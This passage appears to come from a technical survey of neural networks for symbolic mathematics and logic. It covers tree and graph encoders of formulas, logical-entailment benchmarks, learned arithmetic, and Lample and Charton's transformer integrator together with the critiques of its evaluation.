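A recursive network keeps the whole structure. It is one small network applied at each node of the expression tree, from the leaves up, and it gives a single vector for the entire expression. Goller wrote the rule as follows, where l is the vector for the symbol at a node and t₁ to tₙ are the subterms below it:

enc(l(t₁, …, tₙ)) = f_enc(l, enc(t₁), …, enc(tₙ), NIL, …, NIL)

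The small network f_enc has a fixed number of inputs, so a constant vector called NIL fills the place of any missing subterm. For f(a, g(b)), with room for two subterms at each node, the calculation is:

1. enc(a) = f_enc(a, NIL, NIL)
2. enc(b) = f_enc(b, NIL, NIL)
3. enc(g(b)) = f_enc(g, enc(b), NIL)
4. enc(f(a, g(b))) = f_enc(f, enc(a), enc(g(b)))

A second network then turns the last vector into a label or a score.

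In a toy version, every vector is a single number and NIL is 0. The function f_enc takes a number for the symbol (0 for a, 1 for b, −1 for g, 0 for f), adds twice the first subterm's code, subtracts the second's, and applies the logistic function, as the units of the family network do. The code for a is 0.50 and the code for b is 0.73. For g(b) the total is −1 + 2 × 0.73 = 0.46, which gives 0.61. For f(a, g(b)) the total is 2 × 0.50 − 0.61 = 0.39, which gives 0.60. The code for f(b, g(a)) is 0.72, so the two terms get different codes even though they have the same symbol counts.

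Recursive networks partly answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that the node labelled "A and B" had no parts. A recursive network computes the code for a conjunction from the codes for its two halves, using the same weights for every conjunction, but it needs a parser to supply the tree.

Goller and Küchler (1996), in *Learning task-dependent distributed representations by backpropagation through structure*, showed how to train the encoder. For each formula, the procedure lays out one copy of f_enc per node, forming an ordinary layered network in the shape of the formula, and runs backpropagation from the final output down to the leaves. All the copies share the same weights, so the procedure adds up each weight's gradients from all the nodes and updates the weight once.

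In the toy version, suppose that the right output for f(a, g(b)) is 1 and that the network outputs the code 0.60 directly. The weight of 2 on the first subterm is used at both f and g. Increasing it slightly at f changes the error at a rate of −0.049. Increasing it at g raises the code for g(b), which f subtracts, so the error changes at a rate of +0.017. These rates sum to −0.032, so training raises the weight slightly.

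Goller and Küchler emphasized that only the final task shapes the codes. A network that has to detect a certain subterm can discard everything else about the formula. They tested the method on classifying logical terms, from detecting a subterm to recognizing a pattern with variables, and reported better results than earlier approaches.

Küchler (1998) later showed the limits more clearly in *On the Correspondence between Neural Folding Architectures and Tree Automata* by comparing two such tasks. The first was to decide whether a term contains f(a, b), and the second was to decide whether it contains f(X, X), where f is applied to two identical subterms of any size. Küchler proved that a machine with a finite number of states that works up the tree can do the first but not the second, because it would have to remember an arbitrary subterm to compare it with its neighbour. Küchler trained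 the networks on 900 terms of at most 13 symbols and tested them on terms of up to 24.

With codes of nine numbers, the networks averaged 98.6 per cent on f(a, b) and 94.7 per cent on f(X, X). Always giving the more common answer would have scored 59.2 per cent on f(a, b) and 87.1 per cent on f(X, X), so the second result is less impressive than it looks. With codes of 15 numbers, the average on f(X, X) fell to 88.2 per cent. Küchler suspected that 900 examples were too few for a network with 526 weights.

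### Writing a tree as a string

A formula can also go into the network as a string of tokens, just as a sentence does. Prefix notation writes each operator before the things it applies to, so 2+3\*(5+2) becomes

+ 2 \* 3 + 5 2

In prefix notation, each operator comes before its arguments, so 2 + 3 \* (5 + 2) becomes + 2 \* 3 + 5 2. The first + applies to 2 and the expression starting with \*, which in turn applies to 3 and the sum of 5 and 2. Because each operator takes a known number of arguments, the string needs no brackets and represents exactly one tree. *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* writes an integer as several tokens, a sign followed by its digits.

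Writing a formula as a sequence loses no information, but it makes some of it harder to find. In the trees of both P(x, T(f(z)+g(z), v)) ∧ Q(y) and P(y) ∧ Q(x), Q sits directly below the ∧. In prefix notation, however, Q is the eleventh token of the first formula and the fourth token of the second. A sequence network has to learn from examples how to tell which tokens belong together, whereas a recursive network gets this from the tree.

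### Do networks need the tree?

In *Recursive Neural Networks Can Learn Logical Semantics* (2014), Samuel Bowman, Christopher Potts and Christopher Manning at Stanford ran early experiments on whether recursive networks can learn logic at all. Their network predicts which of seven relations holds between two expressions. The expressions can be equivalent (couch, sofa); the first can entail the second (turtle, reptile) or the reverse; they can exclude each other without covering everything (turtle, warthog); they can be exact opposites (able, unable); they can overlap and together cover everything (animal, non-turtle); or they can be independent (turtle, pet). The network encodes the two expressions separately and compares only the resulting vectors, so each vector has to contain everything relevant about its expression.

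They tried two versions of the layer that combines vectors. The plain version multiplies the two child vectors by a matrix of weights, adds a constant and passes the result through a squashing function. The tensor version adds a second term, built from the products of each number in the left vector with each number in the right. Smolensky used the same products to bind a filler to a role, but here training sets the weights on them.

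The first experiment resembled Hinton's family task and used no trees. It used 80 names for sets drawn from a universe of seven things, and a list of the relations between them. The system started with a random vector for each name, trained on 3,200 relations, and was tested on 2,960 others that follow logically from those. The tensor version got 99.6 per cent right and the plain one 94.0 per cent. Always predicting "independent" would have scored 53.8 per cent. In one test case, the training data included the relations that sets 6 and 28 overlap and together cover everything, and that set 24 contains exactly what set 28 leaves out. Everything in set 24 must therefore be in set 6. The tensor version got this right, while the plain one predicted "independent".

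The second experiment tested recursion on pairs of formulas built from six variables with "and", "or" and "not", with at most four different variables in any pair. A program worked out the correct relation by listing every assignment of true and false that satisfies each formula. Six variables allow up to 2⁶⁴ meanings, which the vectors have to distinguish. Training used about 60,000 pairs with up to four operators in each formula, and the test pairs had up to twelve. On short unseen pairs, the plain version scored above 98 per cent and the tensor version above 99. Accuracy fell gradually as the formulas grew, and it fell faster for the tensor version, which had about eight times as many weights in its combining layer. Bowman and colleagues thought that the tensor version had learned many specific small trees directly and so had less need of a general method. A control that added up the word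 vectors reached only 66.6 per cent even on its training data, so the task depends on structure.

The third experiment used short artificial sentences such as "(most turtle) swim" and "(no turtle) move", built from ten quantifiers, five nouns and four verbs. The recursive networks scored 99.2 and 99.7 per cent on unseen pairs of sentences, but this is weaker evidence because the adding-up control reached 93.9 per cent. *Can recursive neural tensor networks learn logical reasoning?* (Bowman, 2013) describes a forerunner of this experiment, in which a network learned familiar patterns of inference perfectly but failed on a few unfamiliar ones.

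None of this shows that a network needs to be given the tree. *Tree-Structured Composition in Neural Networks without Tree-Structured Architectures* (Bowman, Manning and Potts, 2015) tested whether it does by comparing three recursive networks with a sequence network on the same propositional task. The sequence network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads tokens one at a time and updates a running vector, using learned gates to control what the vector keeps. It received the brackets as ordinary tokens, so it had the same information as the recursive networks but had to learn what the brackets mean.

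The three training sets had 62,000, 90,000 and 160,000 pairs, with formulas of up to three, four and six connectives respectively. The LSTM lagged behind the recursive networks on all three. After training on up to four connectives, its accuracy dropped by 10 per cent between test formulas with four connectives and those with five, against 4.4 per cent for the next worst network. After training on up to six, the drop just past the limit was only 3 per cent, and the LSTM generalized better than the best recursive network trained on the smallest set. So the LSTM can learn the structure, but it needs more data, longer formulas or both. The experiment doesn't show which, because the larger sets also had longer formulas. Bowman and colleagues also found that the LSTM's gap behind the recursive networks stayed much the same as the training data grew. They pointed out that every network of this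 kind, recursive or not, must fail beyond some length, because a vector of fixed size and precision can hold only a limited amount of information.

### A harder entailment test

Evans, Saxton and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?*, made a stricter version of the test at DeepMind. The label was a plain yes or no: does A entail B? They worried that random formulas give the answer away. If B has many "or"s, for instance, it is easier to entail, and a network could learn this without looking at A. They therefore collected formulas in fours, such that A₁ entails B₁ and A₂ entails B₂, but A₁ does not entail B₂ and A₂ does not entail B₁. For example:

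- p entails p ∨ q
- ¬p ∧ ¬q entails ¬q
- p does not entail ¬q
- ¬p ∧ ¬q does not entail p ∨ q

Every formula occurs once in a true entailment and once in a false one, so a network that uses only one side of an entailment can do no better than chance. The test set also excludes formulas that match a training formula once variables are renamed.

The 100,000 training examples had up to ten variables and ten operators per formula. The "easy" test matched these settings. The "hard" test had 15 to 20 operators per formula, the "big" test had up to 20 variables and 30 operators, and the "massive" test had 20 to 26 variables. Another test set had 100 examples based on logic textbooks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the main designs. Random guessing would score 50.

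| Network | Easy | Hard | Big | Massive | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of symbol vectors | 57.1 | 51.0 | 55.8 | 49.9 | 56.0 |
| Transformer | 56.8 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 50.3 | 46.9 |
| Convolutional network | 59.7 | 52.6 | 54.9 | 50.4 | 54.0 |
| LSTM | 68.3 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 52.7 | 70.0 |
| Recursive network | 72.2 | 69.7 | 67.9 | 56.6 | 85.0 |
| Recursive network with LSTM units | 77.8 | 74.2 | 74.2 | 59.3 | 75.0 |
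| PossibleWorldNet | 98.6 | 96.7 | 93.9 | 73.4 | 96.0 |

Recursive networks beat sequence networks on every test, although their scores were far below those in the Stanford experiments. One likely reason is that the Stanford formulas used at most four variables per pair. Present-day readers may be most surprised by the transformer, the design behind current language models, which uses attention to relate every token in a sequence to the others. It did no better than a network that ignores the order of the symbols. Evans and colleagues concluded that it could not represent the nested structure of formulas precisely enough. That conclusion was reasonable for a small transformer trained on 100,000 examples, but it poorly predicted what larger ones could do with more data.

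PossibleWorldNet is a recursive network with one addition based on the definition of entailment, under which A entails B if B is true in every possible world where A is true. The network draws up to 256 vectors of random numbers and treats each as a world. Each variable has learned weights that turn a world into a code for that variable. The recursive network then builds codes for A and B in that world, and a final layer estimates whether the world is compatible with A entailing B. The network multiplies these estimates together, so a single world in which A seems true and B false brings the answer close to "no". *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the design doesn't specify what "and" or "not" means, so the network has to learn this in training.

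The network beats the others by a large margin, but a simple program does about as well. Evans and colleagues calculated that checking 256 randomly chosen assignments of true and false would find a counterexample 97.2 per cent of the time on the hard test, where the network scored 96.7 per cent. They took this as a sign that the network had learned something like the same method, with its random vectors standing in for assignments. Examples in the massive test have about 850,000 possible assignments on average, and 256 is 0.03 per cent of that.

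### Encodings that ignore names

In some runs of the same study, Evans and colleagues randomly shuffled the letters used as variable names in every training example, because a network with a separate learned vector for each letter has to learn that the choice of letters makes no difference. This raised the accuracy of weaker sequence and convolutional networks by 2 to 3 points and that of recursive networks by 7 to 15 points.

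A graph encoding makes the shuffling unnecessary because it leaves out the letters altogether. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Premise Selection for Theorem Proving by Deep Graph Embedding*, built such graphs for a system called FormulaNet. For the formula ∀x∃y(P(x) ∧ Q(x, y)), the steps are:

1. Parse the formula into a tree.
2. Draw an edge from each quantifier to every occurrence of its variable, so that ∀ points to both x's and ∃ points to y.
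3. Merge the leaves that stand for the same variable or constant, which leaves one node for x.
4. Replace each variable's name with the word VAR.

The formula ∀u∃v(P(u) ∧ Q(u, v)) gives the same graph. The graph loses no useful information, because its edges still show which quantifier binds each argument of P and Q.

To turn the graph into a vector, each node starts with a vector that stands for its name, and then repeatedly updates it with information from its neighbours. If xᵥ is the current vector of node v and dᵥ is its number of edges, the new vector is

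F_P( xᵥ + (1/dᵥ) [ Σ F_I(xᵤ, xᵥ) + Σ F_O(xᵥ, xᵤ) ] )

The first sum covers the nodes u with an edge into v, the second covers the nodes that v points to, and F_P, F_I and F_O are small trained networks. After a few rounds, each node's vector reflects a wider neighbourhood. The network then takes the largest value in each position across all nodes to get the formula's vector. With no rounds, that vector amounts to a list of which symbols occur.

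This rule can't distinguish f(x, y) from f(y, x), because a sum ignores order. Wang and colleagues therefore added terms for triples made up of a node and two of its arguments in order. They used a different trained network depending on whether the node being updated was the parent, the left argument or the right argument. HolStep contains over two million pairs, each matching a conjecture with a statement that is useful in half the cases. On this dataset, FormulaNet raised the best accuracy from 83 to 90.3 per cent. The earlier networks had read the formulas as strings of characters or tokens.

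FormulaNet still relies on the names of constants and functions. It has a vector for each of the 1,906 constants in its training data and replaces any other constant with UNKNOWN. This is reasonable in a fixed library, where a name means the same thing everywhere. But many provers first rewrite a problem into a standard form and introduce new symbols that mean nothing outside that problem. In the data that Olšák and colleagues used, these made up almost 40 per cent of all symbols.

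Their network therefore uses names only to tell which occurrences of a symbol are the same. Each function or predicate symbol gets its own node, linked to all the places where it occurs. The network has to learn about a symbol from how the problem uses it, which turns out to provide a lot of information. When they trained the network to guess the original names, it got 65 per cent right, and many of its errors were sensible, such as mistaking union for intersection in a theorem that stays true when the two are swapped. It reached about 80 per cent on a premise selection task where simpler networks had reached 76.45. Guided by this network, a small prover solved 49 per cent more problems after the first round of training than it did with an earlier learner that did not use a neural network. The encoding loses a little information, because it represents f(s, t, s) and f(t, s, t) identically.

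### Why most work moved to token sequences

Most of the field chose sequence networks, even though this evidence gave a designer in 2018 good reason to choose a tree or a graph. Lample and Charton explained why in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*: networks that turn trees into trees are more complicated, and much slower to train and use. Formulas differ in shape, so a recursive network has to perform a different calculation for each one, while a sequence network performs the same calculation at every token. Graphics processors are fast when they can run many identical calculations at once, and Bowman and colleagues had already named the ability to use them this way as the sequence network's main advantage.

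The choice of target also mattered, because a single vector for the whole formula is enough to produce a label or a score, while writing an integral or a proof step means producing a new formula. A sequence network does this one token at a time, in the same notation that it reads. It can also be pretrained on a large general body of text before it is trained on the task itself, which is harder to do with a network that needs parsed input. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving* describes later premise-selection models that were trained further on large collections of informal mathematics, which has no formal grammar to supply a tree.

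Judging by the Stanford results, the sequence network's disadvantage was that it needed more and longer examples, which matters much less when a program can generate as many as needed. Researchers still use trees and graphs. Graph networks for premise selection continued to appear into the 2020s, and *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025) compares sequence and tree versions of both LSTMs and transformers for choosing which integration algorithm to run.

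## Generating examples and training a network to write the answer

A program that can generate questions and compute their answers can supply a network with as many training examples as it needs. Arithmetic is the simplest case, since the program only has to pick random numbers and add them. But the network trains only on the kinds of question the program generates, so a high score on test questions from the same program is weak evidence that it can answer other kinds.

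### Running programs and answering exam questions

In *Learning to Execute* (2014), Zaremba and Sutskever trained an LSTM to predict what short computer programs print. One of these programs sets j to 8584, adds 920 to it eight times, adds 1500 and then 7567, and prints 25011. The network reads the program one character at a time and writes the output the same way. It starts with no information that + means addition or that 7 comes after 6, and it would have learned just as well if the characters had been consistently swapped for one another throughout the data.

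The generator had two settings, the number of digits in the integers and the number of nested operations. Because an LSTM reads its input once and has a fixed amount of memory, Zaremba and Sutskever allowed only programs that a single pass can evaluate. They left out nested loops and kept one factor in every multiplication small.

Training on hard programs from the start worked poorly. Curriculum learning, which begins with easy examples and raises the difficulty, sometimes gave worse results than no curriculum at all. The schedule that worked best on programs mixed examples of rising difficulty with examples drawn from the whole range throughout training. Zaremba and Sutskever suspected that a network trained only on five-digit numbers spreads them over its entire memory and then has to rearrange everything to fit a sixth digit, and that a few hard examples early on would prevent this. With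 the combined schedule, the network added pairs of nine-digit numbers with 99 per cent accuracy.

The 99 per cent figure is the accuracy on single characters, and the network received the correct earlier digits when it predicted each digit, even if its own predictions had been wrong. If errors fell at random, about 90 per cent of ten-digit answers would be entirely right. On programs, accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer and the nesting deeper. Many of the wrong answers have the right first and last digits but errors in between. For 5997 − 738, which is 5259, the network trained on the combined schedule wrote 5229, and for 16 × 3071, which is 49136, it wrote 49626.

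Zaremba and Sutskever pointed out that a network could score well without learning to add. It could memorize the sums of all two-digit numbers, split longer numbers into pairs of digits, and put the sums of the pairs side by side, which fails only when one pair carries into the next. They couldn't tell how close their network was to doing this, because their test data came from the same distribution as their training data.

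In *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019), Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues at DeepMind built a dataset that made such shortcuts easier to detect. It covers the British school curriculum up to age 16, except geometry, with some additions. *Enhancing Neural Mathematical Reasoning by Abductive Combination with Symbolic Library* (2022) reports 56 question types. With two million training questions for each type, the total is 112 million.

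For most question types, the generator picks the answer first and works backwards to a question, because random questions tend to be trivial or hopelessly hard. Two random linear equations rarely have whole-number solutions, but the generator can start from r = 4 and c = −37, write −42r + 27c = −1167 and 130r + 4c = 372, and ask for r. Saxton and colleagues also limited the probability of each test question so that at most 2 per cent of the test questions could have occurred in training. A separate set of extrapolation tests used larger numbers, more numbers or more steps than the training questions.

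A transformer with 30 million weights answered 76 per cent of the ordinary test questions and 50 per cent of the extrapolation questions. None of the LSTMs and related networks scored above 58 and 43 per cent. The average hides large differences between question types:

- The transformer scored 90 per cent or more on adding and subtracting several numbers, and the same on multiplying and dividing them. When a question mixed all four operations with brackets, it scored about 50 per cent.
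- It could add seven numbers such as −936 and 162, but for 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 it gave 6.
- One trained copy answered "Calculate 17 \* 4." with 68, and with 69 when the full stop was missing.
- No network could add more numbers than the training questions contained.

Saxton and colleagues concluded that the networks had mostly learned shallow tricks. A long sum can be done in parallel, but an expression with brackets requires intermediate values, and the networks had to produce the answer without writing any down. The LSTM did better when it was given up to 16 blank steps between reading the question and starting its answer. The transformer correctly answered 14 of 40 questions from real exams for 16-year-olds, equivalent to a grade E.

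### Three ways to make an integral

Integration looks like a much harder target. Its reverse, differentiation, finds the rate at which a function changes, and a few mechanical rules always succeed. Integration has no comparably simple procedure. The most general one, the Risch algorithm, takes more than 100 pages to describe, and no computer algebra system (software such as Mathematica or Maple that manipulates formulas exactly) implements all of it. Some functions, such as exp(x²), have no elementary integral, meaning one built from powers, roots, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions.

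In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton, then at Facebook, argued that much of integration is pattern recognition. Anyone who recognizes the form yy′/√(y² + 1), where y′ is the derivative of y, knows that the integral will contain √(y² + 1). The pattern is easy to see when y is x but hard to see when y is a long formula.

Lample and Charton's generators all start from random functions of one variable x. Each function has up to 15 operators, chosen from the four arithmetic operations and 15 functions such as log and sine, and its numbers are nonzero whole numbers from −5 to 5. That allows roughly 10³⁴ expressions. Simple ways of drawing a random formula tend to produce deep or lopsided trees, so they devised a procedure that makes every tree shape equally likely.

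The forward generator draws a random function and integrates it with an existing program, SymPy. For x(x + 4)/(x + 2), for example, SymPy returns x²/2 + 2x − 4 log(x + 2), and the two expressions become a training pair. If SymPy fails, the generator discards the function. This method is slow, and its training data includes only problems that SymPy can solve.

The backward generator draws a random function and differentiates it. If the function is x tan²(x), its derivative is tan²(x) + 2x tan(x)/cos²(x). The derivative becomes the question and the original function becomes the answer. This is fast and doesn't need integration software. But it very rarely produces a simple question such as x³ sin(x), because the generator would have to draw its integral, which has 15 operators, by chance.

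The third generator uses integration by parts. For two functions F and G with derivatives f and g,

∫ F g = F G − ∫ f G

so if the integral of fG is already known, the integral of Fg follows. Take F = x and G = sin(x), which gives f = 1 and g = cos(x). The integral of fG = sin(x) is −cos(x), so the integral of x cos(x) is x sin(x) + cos(x). The new pair joins the collection and can supply the known integral for another. With F = x²/2 and G = cos(x), the known part is x cos(x), and the result is the integral of −(x²/2) sin(x).

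| Generator | Training pairs | Average length of question | Average length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 20 million | 18.9 symbols | 49.6 symbols |
| Backward | 40 million | 70.2 | 21.3 |
| By parts | 20 million | 17.5 | 26.4 |

Lample and Charton simplified the expressions so that the network would not have to learn to write x + 1 + 1 + 1 instead of x + 3, and they removed invalid expressions such as log(0).

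They used similar tricks for differential equations, which relate an unknown function y to its derivatives. The generator draws a solution that contains a constant c, such as y = x log(c/x), and solves it for the constant, which gives c = x e^(y/x). Since c doesn't change with x, the derivative of x e^(y/x) must be zero, which simplifies to xy′ − y + x = 0. This equation is the question, and the function drawn at the start is its answer. For equations that involve the second derivative, the generator starts with a solution that contains two constants and eliminates them one at a time.

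### The network, the search and the check

Lample and Charton treat integration as translation, with the question and answer both written in prefix notation. Their network is an ordinary, modest-sized transformer with six layers and vectors of 512 numbers, and they found that larger ones did no better. It generates the answer one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step.

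The simplest way to use these probabilities is to choose the most likely token at each step. Beam search keeps several partial answers instead of one. With a beam of 10, the program extends each of its ten partial answers by every possible next token, keeps the ten most probable results, and repeats until the answers are complete. This produces a ranked list of ten candidate answers.

A program can check each of the ten candidates by differentiating it and comparing the result with the question. Ordinary translation has no such test for choosing the best candidate. The check doesn't require a reference answer, so it works equally well on problems that nobody has solved. Lample and Charton counted a problem as solved if any candidate passed. The beams also contained the same answer in several forms. For one differential equation, all ten candidates were correct, though nobody had trained the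 network to produce equivalent expressions.

On 5,000 new problems from the generator it was trained on, the network's single best answer was right for 93.6 per cent of the forward problems, 98.4 per cent of the backward ones and 96.8 per cent of those made using integration by parts. Lample and Charton then compared the network with commercial software on 500 problems of each kind, taking the integrals from the backward generator. Mathematica had 30 seconds per problem, while the network usually needed less than one second. The table shows the percentage solved.

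| System | Integrals | First-order equations | Second-order equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematica | 84.0 | 77.2 | 61.6 |
| Maple | 67.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Matlab | 65.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Network, one answer | 98.4 | 81.2 | 40.8 |
| Network, beam of 10 | 99.6 | 94.0 | 73.2 |
| Network, beam of 50 | 99.6 | 97.0 | 81.0 |

Mathematica's time limit explains little of the gap between it and the network on integrals. With three minutes per problem it solved 84.6 per cent, and it would have reached only 86.2 per cent if it had solved every problem on which it ran out of time. Beam search matters a great deal for second-order differential equations, because the network's first choice is wrong more than half the time.

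In one of the integrals that the network solved and Mathematica did not, the numerator is 16x³ − 42x² + 2x and the denominator is the square root of a polynomial of degree eight. The polynomial equals 1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)², and the numerator is the derivative of the expression in brackets. The integral is therefore the inverse sine of 4x⁴ − 14x³ + x². Mathematica found it too once the polynomial was in this form. Lample and Charton had hoped that a network would pick up hidden patterns of this kind.

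### How a generator biases the answers

The same network did badly when the test problems came from a different generator. The scores below are the percentages of problems solved with a beam size of 50.

| Training data | Forward problems | Backward problems | By-parts problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward only | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
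| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The lengths in the earlier table explain most of this. The forward and backward generators both draw a random function of about 20 symbols. The forward generator uses it as the question, and the answer is more than twice as long because integrating tends to lengthen short functions. The backward generator uses it as the answer, and the question is more than three times as long because differentiating also lengthens functions. A network trained only on backward problems therefore learns that answers are short, which is false for a question like x⁵ sin(x), whose integral has many terms. A network trained only on forward problems learns that answers are long. By-parts problems have short questions and fairly short answers, and the network trained on forward problems does well on them.

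Lample and Charton attributed this to the data rather than the network, and the last row of the table partly supports them. A network trained on a mix of the three kinds of problem handles all three, but the table doesn't show how it would do on a fourth. Barket, England and Gerhard noted in *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) that it is unclear whether mixing removes the bias or just teaches the network both sets of patterns.

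### Davis's review

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the work within weeks of its appearance. In *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration* (2019), he called the result impressive but thought the claim to outperform Mathematica was very much overstated.

The main objection is to the choice of test problems. Lample and Charton had a reason to leave out forward problems, since existing software has by definition solved them all. But this left only backward problems, which have long questions and short answers. Davis gives the example of sin(sin(sin(sin(x)))), whose derivative is a product of four factors that each repeat part of the original. The network is very good at undoing this sort of expansion, but few people need to do that, and Davis could understand why the makers of Mathematica had not made it a priority.

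Davis also listed kinds of problem that the test could not include. The function sin²(exp(eˣ)) + cos²(exp(eˣ)) looks complicated but always equals 1, so its integral is x. Rule-based software simplifies it at once. The backward and by-parts generators cannot produce such a question, and the forward one could do so only by chance. Charton confirmed to Davis that the system did not simplify questions first and could not have solved these. Davis didn't think this a serious flaw, because Lample and Charton could add a simplifier or train the network on simple expressions that a program had made complicated. The training questions also contained no letters except x, so Davis was almost certain that the network could not integrate 1/(x² + a²). Nor could it use special functions, the named functions beyond the elementary ones that Mathematica often needs for its answers. This made the comparison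 on differential equations unfair, because Mathematica was searching a much larger space of possible solutions.

A small change to one of the backward questions almost certainly produces a function with no elementary integral. The network will write an answer anyway, and it will be wrong, whereas Mathematica would give up or run out of time. Davis argued that anyone who thinks a wrong answer is worse than none would rank Mathematica far ahead on random complicated functions.

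This last objection is strong against the network alone but weaker when its answers are checked. Differentiating a wrong answer doesn't give back the original function, so the program can reject it and report that it found no answer. As Davis observed, comparing two long expressions requires a good simplifier. A poor one will fail to recognize some correct answers, but it won't accept a wrong one as long as it makes no mistakes of its own. The system therefore depends on symbolic software both to make the training data and to check the results.

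Davis proposed a narrower claim, that the network beats Mathematica and Matlab at integrating enormously complex functions of x whose integrals are much smaller elementary functions, with no constants other than the integers from −5 to 5.

### Near-copies in the test set

Another criticism was that some test questions were not really new. Lample and Charton had argued that the network could not simply have memorized the answers, because 40 million examples are far too few to cover 10³⁴ possible expressions. But that argument depends on how the generator distributes its examples, and a generator that often produces the same short formulas covers those very well.

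Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues checked this in an update to *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?* (2019), their study of networks that rewrite formulas. They replaced every number with the same token, turned every minus into a plus, and looked for each altered test question among the altered training questions. They found no match for 75 per cent of the backward test questions, 35 per cent of the forward ones and 24 per cent of the by-parts ones. Barket and colleagues described this as a possible case of data leakage, in which the training data contain information about the test answers.

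A match of this kind does not always reveal the answer. Under these substitutions 1/(x² + 1) and 1/(x² − 1) count as the same question, but the first integrates to an inverse tangent and the second to a logarithm. In addition, the comparison with Mathematica used backward problems, which had the smallest overlap. Even if a quarter of those 500 problems had a match and the network got all of them right for that reason, it would still have had to solve about 98 per cent of the rest to reach 98.4 per cent overall.

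Piotrowski and colleagues also trained smaller networks on the same data, and one of them solved 67.7 per cent of the backward problems, 64.5 per cent of the by-parts problems and 55.7 per cent of the forward ones. If near-copies explained most of the network's success, the by-parts problems should have been the easiest. The three sets differ in other ways, so this is only a hint that near-copies were not the main reason. In their own experiments on simplifying polynomials, 5 to 15 per cent of the test questions matched a training question when variable names were ignored, and removing these lowered accuracy by only 1 or 2 per cent.

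The near-copies therefore cast more doubt on the high scores for forward and by-parts problems than on the headline result. They also make it hard to tell how the network handles questions of a new form, which Welleck and colleagues later examined by testing the same model for failures.

### How much of the claim survives

A plain transformer with no built-in knowledge of calculus learned to integrate long expressions that commercial software could not, and neither Davis nor Piotrowski and colleagues disputed this. When trained only on problems that SymPy had solved, the network also found some integrals that SymPy could not, such as x² tan(x) + x for the function x²(tan²(x) + 1) + 2x tan(x) + 1. It could not have found these by copying SymPy's answers, but the evidence is modest, because the same network solved only 17.2 per cent of the backward problems and SymPy solved 30 per cent.

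The claim to outperform Mathematica holds only for problems of the backward kind, and a later paper suggests that the size of the lead depends heavily on the test. *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses* (2021) reports 99.79 per cent for a combination of eight networks and 98.30 per cent for Mathematica. That is a lead of about 1.5 points, compared with the more than 14 that Lample and Charton found. Each of the eight networks learned from a different way of writing the questions and answers, and the program applies the same check, using whichever answer differentiates back to the question.

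Davis warned more generally that the method needs an enormous supply of flawless examples, which a program can generate for calculus but not for most real situations. He concluded that the integrator's success was not evidence that the same approach would work on open-ended problems. That conclusion is right about this experiment, whatever other networks have since done with other kinds of data.

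### Networks that choose the routine

Lample and Charton suggested that computer algebra systems might benefit from neural components. A group at Coventry University and Maplesoft, the company behind Maple, took up this idea in a way that avoids wrong answers. Users of such systems expect exact results, so a network that is right 99 per cent of the time is not good enough. Maple already has 13 integration routines, which it tries in a fixed order until one succeeds. If a network chooses the order instead, a bad choice can only waste time or produce a clumsy formula.

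Barket and colleagues began with the training data, and in 2023 they made a new generator by running the Risch algorithm with some of the coefficients left blank. The algorithm tests whether an elementary integral exists, so the test becomes a condition on what can fill the blanks. For a function r(x) divided by log(x), the condition is that x times r(x) must be a constant, so r(x) has to be c/x for some number c. That gives the question c/(x log(x)), with the answer c log(log(x)), and rules out 1/log(x), which has no elementary integral. The generator can be set to produce questions and answers of similar length, and it spends no computation on functions without elementary integrals.

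Maple uses hand-written tests, called guards, to decide whether some of its integration routines are worth trying. Barket, England and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to Predict the Applicability of Symbolic Integration Routines*, trained a small transformer for each of 11 routines to predict whether that routine would succeed. They used 1.5 million expressions from six generators, including the original three. They also replaced most numbers with general tokens and then deleted duplicates, which removes many near-copies of the kind Piotrowski and colleagues had found.

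The networks were right 93 to 99 per cent of the time. The Trager routine, which handles functions with roots, succeeds on only 16 per cent of the problems the existing guard lets through, compared with 92 per cent of those the network lets through. The network is far slower than a guard, which takes about a millionth of a second. Barket and colleagues expected it to make up for this by avoiding failed attempts, but had not yet measured the total time. When they looked at which symbols influenced the predictions, they found that an absolute value sign made the network for the Risch routine much less likely to predict success. Experts confirmed that the algorithm is not designed to handle absolute values, which suggested an easy improvement to the hand-written guard.

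*Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* ranks the routines by how short their answers will be. For r² cos²(x) + r² sin²(x), Maple's usual order gives a sum of two products full of sines and cosines, while the routine the network chose gives r²x. Davis had used this kind of trick question against the integrator.

The system first uses a set of networks to discard routines that will probably fail, then uses another network to rank the rest. On 50,000 test problems, the first stage cut attempts from 93,845 to 57,411 but lowered accuracy by just under two percentage points. The best version picked the routine that gave the shortest answer for nearly 90 per cent of generated problems. It read each formula as a tree. In every comparison, the tree version of a network did better than the sequence version, though only modestly for transformers.

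The group also tested the network on 13,040 problems from Maple's test suite, which Maplesoft has built up over the years from bug reports and user questions. Accuracy dropped to 73 per cent, or 80 per cent if any answer within 10 per cent of the shortest length counted as correct. The second figure was about 17 points better than Maple's fixed order. Of the problems that the network got wrong, 57 per cent contained letters standing for unknown constants, like the a in ax² + b. None of the million training examples contained such letters.

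## Building the steps of inference into the network

Lample and Charton's integrator had no calculus built in and needed tens of millions of examples to learn to integrate. Other researchers took a procedure that already performs inference, such as a theorem prover's search, and built part of it into the network, so the network had less to learn. Backpropagation computes how a small change in each weight would change the error, but a logical step either applies or doesn't. Each of these designs therefore has to replace an all-or-nothing part of the procedure with one that varies smoothly.

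### A prover that accepts near matches

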